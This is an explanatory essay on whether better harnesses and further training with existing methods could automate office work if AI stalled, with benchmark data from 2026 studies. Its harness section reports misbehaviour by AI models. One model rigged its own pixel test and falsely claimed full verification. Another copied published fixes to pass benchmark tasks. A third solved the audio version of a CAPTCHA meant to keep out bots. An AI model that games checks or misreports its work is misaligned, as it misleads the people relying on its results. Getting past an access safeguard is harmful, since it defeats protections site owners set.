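# If AI stopped improving, could engineering alone still automate most work?

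## What does it mean for AI to stall, and what is claimed would follow?

In debates about artificial intelligence and work, a stall means that AI makes no further fundamental advances. People can suppose a stall without expecting one, in order to separate the effects of better AI from the effects of better use of existing AI, which normally arrive together. Some researchers hold that better use alone would let engineers automate much of the economy's work. Others hold that present systems lack something engineers cannot add from outside, most often the ability to learn on the job. The debate is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and about white-collar work, done at a desk and largely on a computer.

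### The claim of May 2025

Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put the claim in a form that journalists soon repeated. Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025, in an episode titled *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Bricken said that white-collar tasks would probably be automated within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls". He thought this would hold even for someone who regards the models as "spiky" (strong at some things, weak at others) and without general intelligence. He argued that the work is worth so much money, and data on it is easy enough to collect, that his conclusion would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model".

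Douglas then specified that if algorithmic progress stopped, companies could still automate office jobs with the algorithms they already had, as long as they collected plenty of suitable data. He thought the expense would be easily worthwhile compared with the total salaries employers pay for such work.

In Bricken and Douglas's scenario, the invention of new training algorithms stalls, but training continues. Companies would keep gathering records of how people do their jobs, building practice tasks with automatic scores, and training models on them, one kind of task after another. By the end of the five years, the resulting models would be much better at office work than those at the start.

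Patel asked whether this data would be recordings of everything people do at work or practice tasks built from those recordings. Douglas said he had a mixture in mind. If a company could train a model on "every screen in America", he said, it could then give the model longer practice tasks with results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. Nobody had such a collection of recordings. Earlier in the conversation, Patel had asked whether engineers would have to build a bespoke practice environment for every skill, which might mean a decade of grinding. Douglas called that a question of efficiency, since a company can either pay people to prepare lessons or pay for computing power and let the model try until it succeeds. Patel suggested that companies would have reason to pay because a skill taught once is available to every copy of the model,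 whereas employers pay wages for the same task over and over.

The forecast extrapolates from two fields unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, and it was made by people who knew the methods well and whose employer sells the models. Douglas said that reinforcement learning had conclusively brought language models to expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that there was no evidence of models learning as fast as people do. He did not estimate what the data would cost, and he remarked that nobody had built anything for tax work like the standard tests for software engineering. The forecast also covers only desk work. Both men expected robotics to lag behind, and Douglas warned of a "pretty terrible decade" in which people lose office jobs before machines bring material abundance.

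### How a model is made and put to work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Pre-training is the stage that gives the weights most of their content. The model predicts an enormous amount of text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. As Bricken pointed out, the model gets a very dense signal because every token yields a correction.

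Post-training then steers the model towards particular behaviour. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In one common form of post-training, people compare two answers and the training program moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Douglas considered people rather poor judges for this purpose because, for example, they favour longer answers. The newer form, which he credited with the progress of the year before, uses rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. These rewards are sparse, since the model may take a great many steps before it receives a single score, and it learns nothing useful unless it sometimes succeeds. Pre-training makes the model competent enough to earn its first rewards.

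The company then deploys the model, running many copies for its customers with the weights fixed, so nothing a customer types changes them. Douglas said in May 2025 that users had no way to train the model on their corrections; the products instead saved notes as text and included them in the model's input the next time.

Notes of this kind belong to the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory, retries and checks. The harness can greatly affect what a customer gets. Bricken recalled that about a year earlier people had used models through a chat window, copying text in and out by hand, whereas a 2025 agent could fetch its own information and store facts for later. A related idea is elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or settings to bring out ability a model already has. Bricken's example was a long prompt by the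 journalist Kelsey Piper for guessing where someone took a photograph, which asked the model to form five hypotheses and give each a probability. He believed the model would do worse without such prompting, though he had not tested this.

### Frozen models and frozen methods

In this account, "stall" can mean two different things. If models are frozen, nobody trains any model further, and only what surrounds the model can improve. If methods are frozen, nobody finds a new training algorithm, but companies can still run the known ones on new data and tasks.

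| What could still improve | Frozen models | Frozen methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | No | No |
| Skills that come from training on new data and tasks | No | Yes |
| The harness and elicitation | Yes | Yes |
| The price of running a model | Yes | Yes, and companies can also train smaller, cheaper models |
| Integration into firms | Yes | Yes |

If algorithms stopped improving, companies could in principle still use the existing ones to train ever larger models. Bricken and Douglas did not say whether their stall would allow this, but it matters little to their argument, which relies on data.

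Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* borrows a four-step sequence from the essay *AI as Normal Technology*: invention (a new way to train models), innovation (a product built on the invention), adoption (people and firms choose the product) and diffusion (firms and governments change their processes, laws and norms to suit it). Each step depends on the one before, and experience from the later steps feeds back into the earlier ones. A stall with frozen methods blocks only invention, so a firm's experience with a product can still become training data for the next version. With frozen models, that experience can improve the product and the firm's procedures, but it cannot change the model's weights.

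Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has repeatedly claimed that AI would cause years of disruption even if it stopped improving, each time about a different generation of models. In late 2024, he argued in *The Present Future*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that if development stopped that day, people would still face years of change in fitting GPT-4-class systems into the world. At the turn of 2026 he told Knowledge at Wharton, "We could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption." In a March 2026 social media post, reproduced in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), he put the period of disruption at five to ten years and predicted that the halted technology "would still transform a substantial portion of white collar work", often unrecognisably.

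The models improved a good deal between late 2024 and March 2026, yet Mollick's estimate in years stayed much the same. This fits his view that the delay comes from people working out how to use the technology in each industry. His evidence in the 2024 essay was a set of demonstrations. In one, he gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a video of a construction site and a couple of prompts, and it wrote up the hazards in order of priority. He expected more work on the system to lower its error rate and cost "even if no new models are released", but he also said that he was no expert on site safety and would be surprised if the output contained no serious errors. In another, he had the model test two shopping websites as a naive customer and judged its report quite solid. A reader who works in usability replied that the report was poor and would convince only a non-expert. Such demonstrations show that a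 model can produce output in the right form, but they are weak evidence that an employer could rely on it.

Mollick's premise is bolder than Bricken and Douglas's because he assumes engineers would have less to work with, but his conclusion is more modest. His words "disruption" and "transform" are compatible with nearly everyone keeping a job that has changed a lot. In the Wharton interview, he called it a little unrealistic to expect AI companies to soon build a machine that replaces all human labour, though he would not rule it out. Neither claim follows from the other, so someone could consistently accept Mollick's and reject Bricken's.

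The ambiguity is older than both. AM (2022) posted *How much white collar work could be automated using existing ML models?* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research, in May 2022. The post asked readers to suppose that progress stopped at that point, when the models were GPT-3 and PaLM for text and DALL-E 2 and Imagen for pictures. In this scenario, start-ups would have a few years to build convenient tools on these models, competition would push prices down to a small multiple of the computing cost, and customers could fine-tune the models (train them a little further) on their own data. AM asked whether 1%, 10% or 30% of all office hours would disappear.

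The commenter Dagon guessed a few percent over a few years, arguing that most of the value of office work lies in judgement and in knowing which person stands behind a piece of work, so the tools would speed people up but seldom replace them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought that AM had not gone far enough. He imagined a government that pays a million people to predict random internet text. GPT-3 would already have taken all of their jobs, because it was trained to predict internet text. Perhaps, he suggested, models were mediocre at valuable work mainly because nobody had trained them on it, and a trillion examples of one important task might change that. His suggestion outlined the frozen-methods claim three years before the podcast, though he offered it as a suspicion and asked for counterarguments.

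### How the retellings joined the two

Others soon repeated Bricken and Douglas's remarks without some of their conditions. Earlier in the conversation, without mentioning a stall, Douglas had said that the world was almost guaranteed to get "a drop-in white collar worker" within five years. He meant a system that can take a human employee's place without the work around it being rearranged. In Fortune, Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans*, printed this as "a drop in white-collar workers", which turned a forecast about a product into a forecast of falling employment, and added that Douglas expected it even if progress stalled. Nolan did quote Douglas's condition about the right kinds of data.

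Marketing AI Institute's *AI Experts Say White Collar Jobs Will Be Automated in 5 Years* bases the forecast on the claim that "the models are already that good", and mentions job-specific data only in passing. By March 2026 the condition that such data be collected was gone. gentic.news' *Anthropic Study Reveals Current AI Models Could Automate Most White-Collar Jobs* (2026), which credits a post on X, presents what appears to be the podcast exchange as a study. It claims that existing models can already automate most white-collar jobs and that the five years are only the time companies need to adopt them. Bricken used "hand spoon" to mean training a model on each task, but the article takes it to mean people feeding tasks by hand to a finished model, which it claims is already cheaper than human labour.

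The result combines Mollick's premise that models are frozen with Bricken's conclusion that most white-collar jobs will disappear within five years. Neither of them made this combined claim, which is much stronger than either original. The podcast doesn't support it, because Douglas's whole argument depends on new data and new training.

### Tasks, jobs and wages

People who disagree about a stall often define broad automation differently. It can mean that AI does most tasks, weighted by the hours they take, that employers no longer need people in most of today's jobs, or that AI does the tasks for which employers now pay most of the wages. The last measure is the sum of w × a over all occupations, divided by the sum of w, where w is an occupation's yearly pay and a is the share of its hours that AI takes over.

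The same AI system can automate very different shares of a company's work depending on the measure. Suppose a company employs 100 support agents at $40,000 a year and 20 lawyers at $200,000, all working the same hours, and AI takes over 90% of the agents' hours and 10% of the lawyers'. Measured by tasks, AI has automated 92 of 120 working years, or 77%. Measured by wages, it has automated $4 million of $8 million, or 50%. No jobs disappear if each person keeps the rest of their own work. If the company instead pools the remaining support work, ten agents can do it and 90 jobs disappear, or 75% of the total.

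Bricken's sentence moves between levels, from white-collar jobs to "job tasks" that will be automated. Douglas's drop-in worker claim is about jobs, and his comparison with total salaries is about wages. AM's question about office hours is at the task level. In his written reply for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel estimated that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI stalled. That figure is for jobs and is compatible with far wider automation of tasks. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, he sets the bar for artificial general intelligence at automating about 98% of all jobs, or 95% of white-collar work for near-term debates, because robotics is slower. Mollick's "transform" doesn't specify any of these levels, which makes his claim hard to refute.

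A count of jobs also becomes outdated as new occupations appear. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. AI could eventually automate most of today's occupations while a large share of people worked in new ones.

### A stall that has not happened

Frontier AI had not stalled by late 2026, though calls to slow development had put a deliberate stall under discussion. In the interview where he spoke of ten years of disruption, Mollick said the biggest news of 2025 was that progress had not slowed. In July 2026 the newsletter *Confluence for 7.5.26* (2026) reported that Claude Fable had created a "massive" capability overhang, the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. By its account, some users were running teams of agents on assignments of five to ten hours,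 while most people still used a free chatbot for something close to web search. This is the impression of enthusiasts, not a survey. If it is roughly right, freezing models in mid-2026 would have left engineers far more unused ability to work with than freezing them in May 2022, and a forecast made about GPT-3 or Claude Opus 4 needs to be redone for each later starting point.

Nobody can observe the effects of a stall directly. As AM conceded in 2022, the technology is spreading and improving at the same time, so a world in which it only spreads has to be imagined. When a firm gets more work out of AI in 2026 than it did in 2025, the gain reflects both better models and better use of them. The most informative evidence comes from comparisons that hold the model fixed. Researchers can run the same weights in a plain harness and in a better one, or compare two firms that use the same model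 in different ways, and any difference in the results cannot come from the model. To test frozen methods, they can keep the algorithm fixed and add data or practice tasks. Such experiments last weeks or months, while the claims concern five or ten years, so they measure early gains better than the point at which the gains run out.

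## How much more can be got from a model whose weights never change?

Engineers can still change a frozen model's harness, which determines what the model reads, which tools it can use, how often it may retry and what checks its work. In 2026 several groups measured the effects of such changes, mostly on programming and other command-line work, because a computer can score the results.

### What each part of a harness repairs

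*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions towards a goal. It divides the harness into six jobs: showing the model the state of its surroundings, choosing what goes into its input, running the loop of steps, carrying out the model's actions, storing results between steps and checking the work.

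Without tools, a model cannot look anything up or change anything. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on WebArena, a test on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, completed 13.1% of the tasks as a bare model and 54.6% in the best harness. A tool's design matters too. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often left out a required field when it called the editing tool in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops a run after repeated identical failures. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 48 stopped runs to this mistake. The model avoided it in openJiuwen, a harness with separate tools for writing a new file and editing an old one.

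A harness also has to return errors in a form the model can use. Li and colleagues compared two runs in which Kimi K3 had to move a text box within an image. Both times the model started the image editor GIMP with a command that never finishes. PI, a minimal harness, sets no time limit on commands, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then identified the missing quit instruction, found that GIMP had already written the output file, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. The model was partly lucky that the file was there, but without the time limit it could not have looked for it.

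Context management selects and shortens what the model reads, because a long job can exceed the model's input limit or bury important facts in old messages. In one task that Li and colleagues examined, openJiuwen reduced 1,450 messages, about 834,000 tokens, to about 7,800 tokens. The shortened version kept the location of the file to deliver, the scores so far, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume. With Kimi K3, which can take in a million tokens, openJiuwen had to do this in only one of 63 difficult tasks, so overflow was rarely the problem.

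Saved notes carry a plan, a partial result or a list of failed attempts from one session to the next, and some developers use them as a substitute for learning on the job. Guo and colleagues warn that long-running agents often fail because the harness has saved the wrong notes, cannot find the ones the agent needs or treats an outdated note as current.

Decomposition splits a job into steps small enough for the model to do well. Agentless, a harness for repairing software, always locates the fault, writes a repair and then validates it, whereas SWE-agent lets the model choose each next step. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 38.8% with Agentless and 23.2% with SWE-agent. Sometimes only the order of steps is wrong. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often recorded their changes in the project's history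 too early and so submitted an empty patch. Adding a single check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%.

A separate critic is a second copy of the model, or a different model, that reviews the work and sends it back. Developers have run worker-critic loops on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of paid freelance projects. A critic helps only if it has evidence that the worker lacked or ignored. Li and colleagues read all 45 hard command-line tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. The model finished 35 of them with a report, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. openJiuwen prompts the model to check its work again before finishing, but the prompt never determined the outcome in the matched runs that Li and colleagues read.

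One failure shows why. The model had to design a small game console whose video output matched a reference pixel for pixel, and it had to write its own test for this. It removed most of the mismatch through real repairs, then brought the measured mismatch to zero by comparing frame 40 of the design's output with frame 60 of its own simulation. It took the zero as proof of success. When the harness prompted for a final check, the model reran the same faulty test. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

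Some harness features raise a score without making the system more useful to an employer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs a widely used programming test, reports that a frontier model with internet access copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-sharing site GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) and asked the user to solve it. openJiuwen automatically told it to continue, and the model installed a speech recogniser and solved the audio version itself.

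### Why retries depend on the checker

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of independent attempts at a task, and the harness allows up to five. A checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and the harness delivers the first one accepted. With a perfect checker, the task fails only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The success rate therefore rises from 40% to about 92%.

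Suppose the checker still accepts every correct answer but also lets through a quarter of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the harness delivers a correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time (a quarter of 60%), and tries again the remaining 45% of the time. Over five attempts, the chance of a correct delivery is 0.4 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + 0.45⁴), or about 71%. About 27% of tasks end with a wrong answer that has passed the check.

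| Arrangement | Ends correct | Ends wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Five attempts, perfect checker | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Five attempts, checker accepts a quarter of wrong answers | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Ten attempts, same checker | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| Five attempts, checker accepts a tenth of wrong answers | 83% | 12% | 5% |

Doubling the number of attempts adds only about one percentage point, because the harness usually delivers an answer, right or wrong, within the first few. Even with unlimited attempts, the share of correct answers cannot rise above 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or 73%. A better checker adds 12 points. A perfect checker also helps an employer because someone can see every remaining failure and pass it to a person, whereas the leaky checker lets through errors that look like finished work.

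Programmers can often check code well by running it. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task. A legal memo or a marketing plan has no equivalent test.

The example also assumes that the attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. A 40% success rate could instead mean that the model always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest. Retries would then add nothing, even with a perfect checker. With the leaky checker, they would raise the share of tasks ending in a wrong answer from 15% after one attempt to 46% after five, because each new attempt at a task the model cannot solve gives the checker another chance to approve one. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, so engineers cannot tell from an average score how much retries would help.

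### What happens when only the harness changes

Public leaderboards show wide gaps between harnesses running the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. For those models, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. Among early-2026 models, GPT-5.3-Codex ranged from 64.7% to 78.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% to 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%.

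The gaps on SWE-bench Verified look similar for older models and much smaller for newer ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, though the lowest score appears to belong to an earlier version of the model and the other five were between 49.0% and 53.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands. Anthropic reported 80.9% in its own harness. Guo and colleagues caution that they took these figures from separate reports with different prompts, settings and computing budgets, which may explain part of each gap.

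Li and colleagues ran a more uniform comparison. They tested five models in each of four harnesses, also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses, and ran each pairing once on the same tasks. The table shows how many tasks each pairing solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4, a harder successor.

| Model (2026) | Worst harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 (PI) | 36 (OpenHands) |
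| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (OpenHands) | 38 (PI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 (PI) | 27 (DeepSeek Harness) |
| Kimi K3 | 7 (OpenHands and PI) | 18 (openJiuwen) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 (OpenHands) | 6 (DeepSeek Harness) |

PI is the best harness for GPT-6 Astra and the worst for Claude Opus 5, so engineers cannot rely on one design to work well for every model. Each task was run only once, so chance can move a score by several tasks. The smaller gaps may mean little, but the 17-task gap for Claude is hard to explain by chance. Spending more did not reliably help. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 a task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it scored 8 points lower.

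SWE-Bench Pro V2, by contrast, found that the choice of harness made little difference for two of the three models tested. Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, all open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, for 5,778 runs in all. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. The difference in score between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

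These results are compatible with the gaps on Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% to 98% of the tasks in every harness, which left almost no room for improvement. All three harnesses were also competent general-purpose designs. The choice of harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi (called PI in Li and colleagues' study) and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

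Harnesses with similar average scores can solve different tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 21 tasks in Pi that it missed in mini-swe-agent, and 15 in mini-swe-agent that it missed in Pi. Together, the two harnesses solved 635 of the 642 tasks, or 98.9%, compared with 96.6% for the better one alone. A company could get this gain by running both, but only if it chose correctly between their answers. Much of the gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from using a different harness.

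The most striking recent gap between harnesses for a frontier model is on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for the same model. Astra reached 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The higher score matters more for the question of a stall, because changing the harness added 37 points without a change of model. That gain may not carry over to office work, since few office tasks respond to every move and score the result exactly.

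Models can also do some harness engineering themselves. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started three models with a minimal harness and had each model repeatedly revise its own, with its weights fixed. In each round, the program grouped the failed runs by cause, the model proposed several small changes, and the program kept only those that raised the score on one of two sets of tasks without lowering it on the other. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose logs the models never saw, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1% and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%.

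These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The procedure used scores on the unseen tasks to help decide which changes to keep, so it favoured changes that happened to do well on them. The starting harness was also deliberately bare, and a company that already has a good one would gain less. Still, the loop found sensible repairs that no human engineer had designed, such as creating the required output file earlier and stopping commands that kept failing.

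### Harder problems, or the same ones more often?

A higher score can mean that a model now solves tasks it could never solve before, or that it succeeds more often on tasks it sometimes solved already. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) calls the first expansion and the second elicitation, and tries to separate them.

They measured pass@k, the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k attempts. If a system succeeds c times in n runs of a task, its estimated pass@k for that task is 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n include at least one success. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@64 shows how many tasks the system can solve given 64 attempts and a perfect checker to pick out a correct one.

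The researchers kept a small model fixed and had Claude Opus 5 revise its harness. Claude read the code, scores and logs of earlier versions and proposed up to 40 revisions, and the researchers chose one based on its results on separate tasks. They then ran the original and revised harnesses 64 or 128 times on each test task. For comparison, they ran the original harness with a larger model from the same family, or with the small model using more reasoning effort.

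On three tasks with a fixed input, the small model was GPT-OSS-20B and the large one was GPT-OSS-120B, both released by OpenAI in August 2025. Each cell shows accuracy on one attempt, then the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task | Small model, original harness | Small model, revised harness | Large model, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charges in a legal case (LawBench) | 19% / 53% | 44% / 56% | 28% / 60% |
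| Diagnosis from described symptoms | 82% / 96% | 85% / 95% | 85% / 96% |
| Finding the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 6% / 28% | 10% / 32% | 17% / 35% |

On the legal task, the new harness more than doubled the small model's accuracy, raising it above a much larger model's, but hardly changed which cases the small model could solve at all. With the original harness, it solved 53 of 100 cases at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and seven others. Of the 25-point gain in accuracy, 21 points came from the 49 cases it could solve with either harness.

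Tasks in which the model acts and looks things up leave more room for expansion. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. For a question about the producer of *Blow Out*, the original harness searched twice with nearly the same words and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The revised harness used what the first search had found to write the second query. It reached the page 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. A company whose agent cannot reach the right database has the same problem, and engineers can fix it without changing the model.

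The gains shrank on the hardest questions. On the hard part of HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, solved 71% of questions at least once in 128 attempts in the original harness and between 71% and 73% in the revised ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78% in the original harness. In one optimisation run, all 40 candidate harnesses stayed below the larger model on hard questions, however many attempts were allowed. Giving hard questions more weight during optimisation raised accuracy on a single attempt from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but did not change the share solved at least once.

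The evidence for this ceiling is thin. The percentages are consistent with a hard subset of only 41 questions, in which case the gap between 73% and 78% is two questions. On the hard part of AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps, the best revised harness did expand what the model could solve, raising the share of tasks solved at least once from 83% to 92%. However, the same model with more reasoning effort also reached 92%.

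A harness tuned for some tasks can also perform worse than the original on others. When Kim and colleagues moved the harness from the first three tasks to three new ones, the share of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the original harness. The revised code chose its instructions based on the number of possible labels and their average length. For a banking task with many short labels, it chose a template written for legal cases, where several charges can apply at once, so the model gave two answers to a question that allowed one. An employer would have to test and adjust the harness for each kind of work.

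Kim and colleagues' distinction matters for the forecasts about office work. An employer who wants invoices processed correctly benefits greatly when a model goes from succeeding sometimes to succeeding almost always, even if it learns no new skills. So elicitation would widen the use of AI in work it can already do sometimes. It would help much less with work the model can't do at all, which full automation of a job would often include.

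### What a loop can compute that one pass cannot

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, ask why simple loops help models that are already capable. Their central example is deciding whether any route leads from a start to a target on a map of N points joined by one-way arrows.

The model only has to look up whether an arrow runs from one given point to another. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached, asks the model about the arrows leading from each, and adds any new points until it finds the target or has no points left to check. A map of N points takes at most N² questions, so a 100-point map takes at most 10,000.

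Answering the whole question at once is harder for a model of fixed depth, because it performs the same number of layers of computation however long the route is. Gai and colleagues proved that such a model cannot answer correctly for all maps, even if it can write out intermediate steps whose total length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture (NL ⊄ TC⁰), roughly that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every problem of this route-finding kind.

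So a harness can give a fixed model abilities that it lacks in a single pass, which is more than elicitation. But the theorem assumes that the harness already contains a correct procedure and that the model never makes an error on any step. Procedures for finding a route have been in textbooks for decades, but nobody has written down a comparable one for running an audit or winning a client. Even a model that is right 99% of the time on each step would complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time.

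In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, solved about 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems in one attempt. A harness that arranged 85 calls in a tree, with some calls proposing solutions and others combining them, reached 43.6%. The researchers then trained the same model on records of the harness's runs, hoping it would learn to do the whole procedure in one pass, but its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters (weights) instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap.

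Longer reasoning can serve the same purpose. In an arithmetic test with 20 operations, models that wrote out only a few intermediate steps needed the harness, while those that wrote out 19 or 20 did as well without it. The reasoning models of 2026 routinely write long chains of steps, so they may already get much of the benefit of such a harness within a single answer. Gai and colleagues also tested QED-Nano, a small model that specialists had trained for Olympiad proofs. Trees of up to seven calls brought no reliable gain, and a clear gain appeared only with a tree of 40.

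### Why weaker models may gain more

A harness tends to help weaker models more because they make more of the mistakes it can easily catch, such as malformed tool calls, repeated commands and missing output files. Developers increasingly train stronger models to plan, use tools and recover from errors without outside help, so the harness has less to add. A model that already scores 97% can also gain at most three points. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the performance of Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied most between harnesses. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, Harness-Bench, in which weaker models were also more sensitive to the choice of harness.

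Their own results do not follow this pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models, had the largest gap, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest, had the smallest. Li and colleagues concluded that how a model tends to behave matters more than its overall strength. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which left little room for any harness to improve it, and between 30% and 57% on Terminal-Bench 4, depending on the harness.

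Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a task and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. If the model solves the task with probability p on a single attempt, retrying raises its success rate by 1 − (1−p)⁵ − p. The gain is 5 points if p is 95%, 52 points if p is 40% and 8 points if p is 2%, with a peak near one third. Retries therefore help most on tasks that a model solves some of the time. Those tasks are harder for a stronger model, so weaker models gain more on easy work and stronger models gain more on difficult work. Whenever models stopped improving, there would still be tasks they solved only some of the time, and engineers could raise the success rate on those.

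### How much headroom is left

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, with the research institute Epoch AI, 2023) reviews published techniques for improving a model after its main training, including tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better data. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. These estimates predate current systems, and some cover techniques that involve further training, so they do not all apply to models whose weights never change. The gains from different techniques may also overlap.

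For more recent systems, a better harness can raise scores about as much as a new model release. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points. In one fixed harness, scores rose 19 points from GPT-5 (35.2%, released in August 2025) to GPT-5.2 (54.0%), then 11 points to GPT-5.3-Codex (64.7%, released in February 2026). On that test, moving from a poor harness to a good one was worth roughly a few months of model progress at the pace of that period.

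This could overstate the gains available after a freeze, since many companies already use a good harness. It could also understate them, because nobody knows how close the best current harness comes to the best possible one. The ARC-AGI-3 result came from a harness with features that the model's own developer designed, and few kinds of office work have received that much attention. A freeze would also help engineers, because a harness built for a frozen model would stay useful for years. At present, a harness fitted to one model may work badly with its successor, and engineers then have to start again.

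The evidence supports only a rough estimate. If models stopped improving in autumn 2026, better harnesses might plausibly improve performance on command-line and programming tasks as much as one or two model releases would, with larger gains where an agent lacks access to information or its harness handles context badly. Nearly all the experiments used tasks with automatic scoring, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. Engineers would first have to build a checker for that work. Where only an expert can tell a good result from a bad one, extra attempts mostly give the expert more to review.

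## How far can more training with today's methods go?

If companies can keep training models with today's methods, they could still teach them skills they lack. Bricken and Douglas base their forecast on this. The main tool is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring on which a model practises.

### From a recorded job to an adjusted model

To train a model to process expense claims, a developer first records how clerks do the job, including which screens they open and which claims they send back. The developer can then train the model directly on these recordings. This is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to take each step in a good example of the finished job, much as pre-training makes it more likely to produce each word in a text.

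The developer then builds a simulated workplace, such as a copy of the expense software filled with invented employees, receipts and a company policy. Each task has an instruction and a grader, a program or another model that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* in early 2026. In one of their examples, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates in a copy of Airbnb. In another, it builds a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks.

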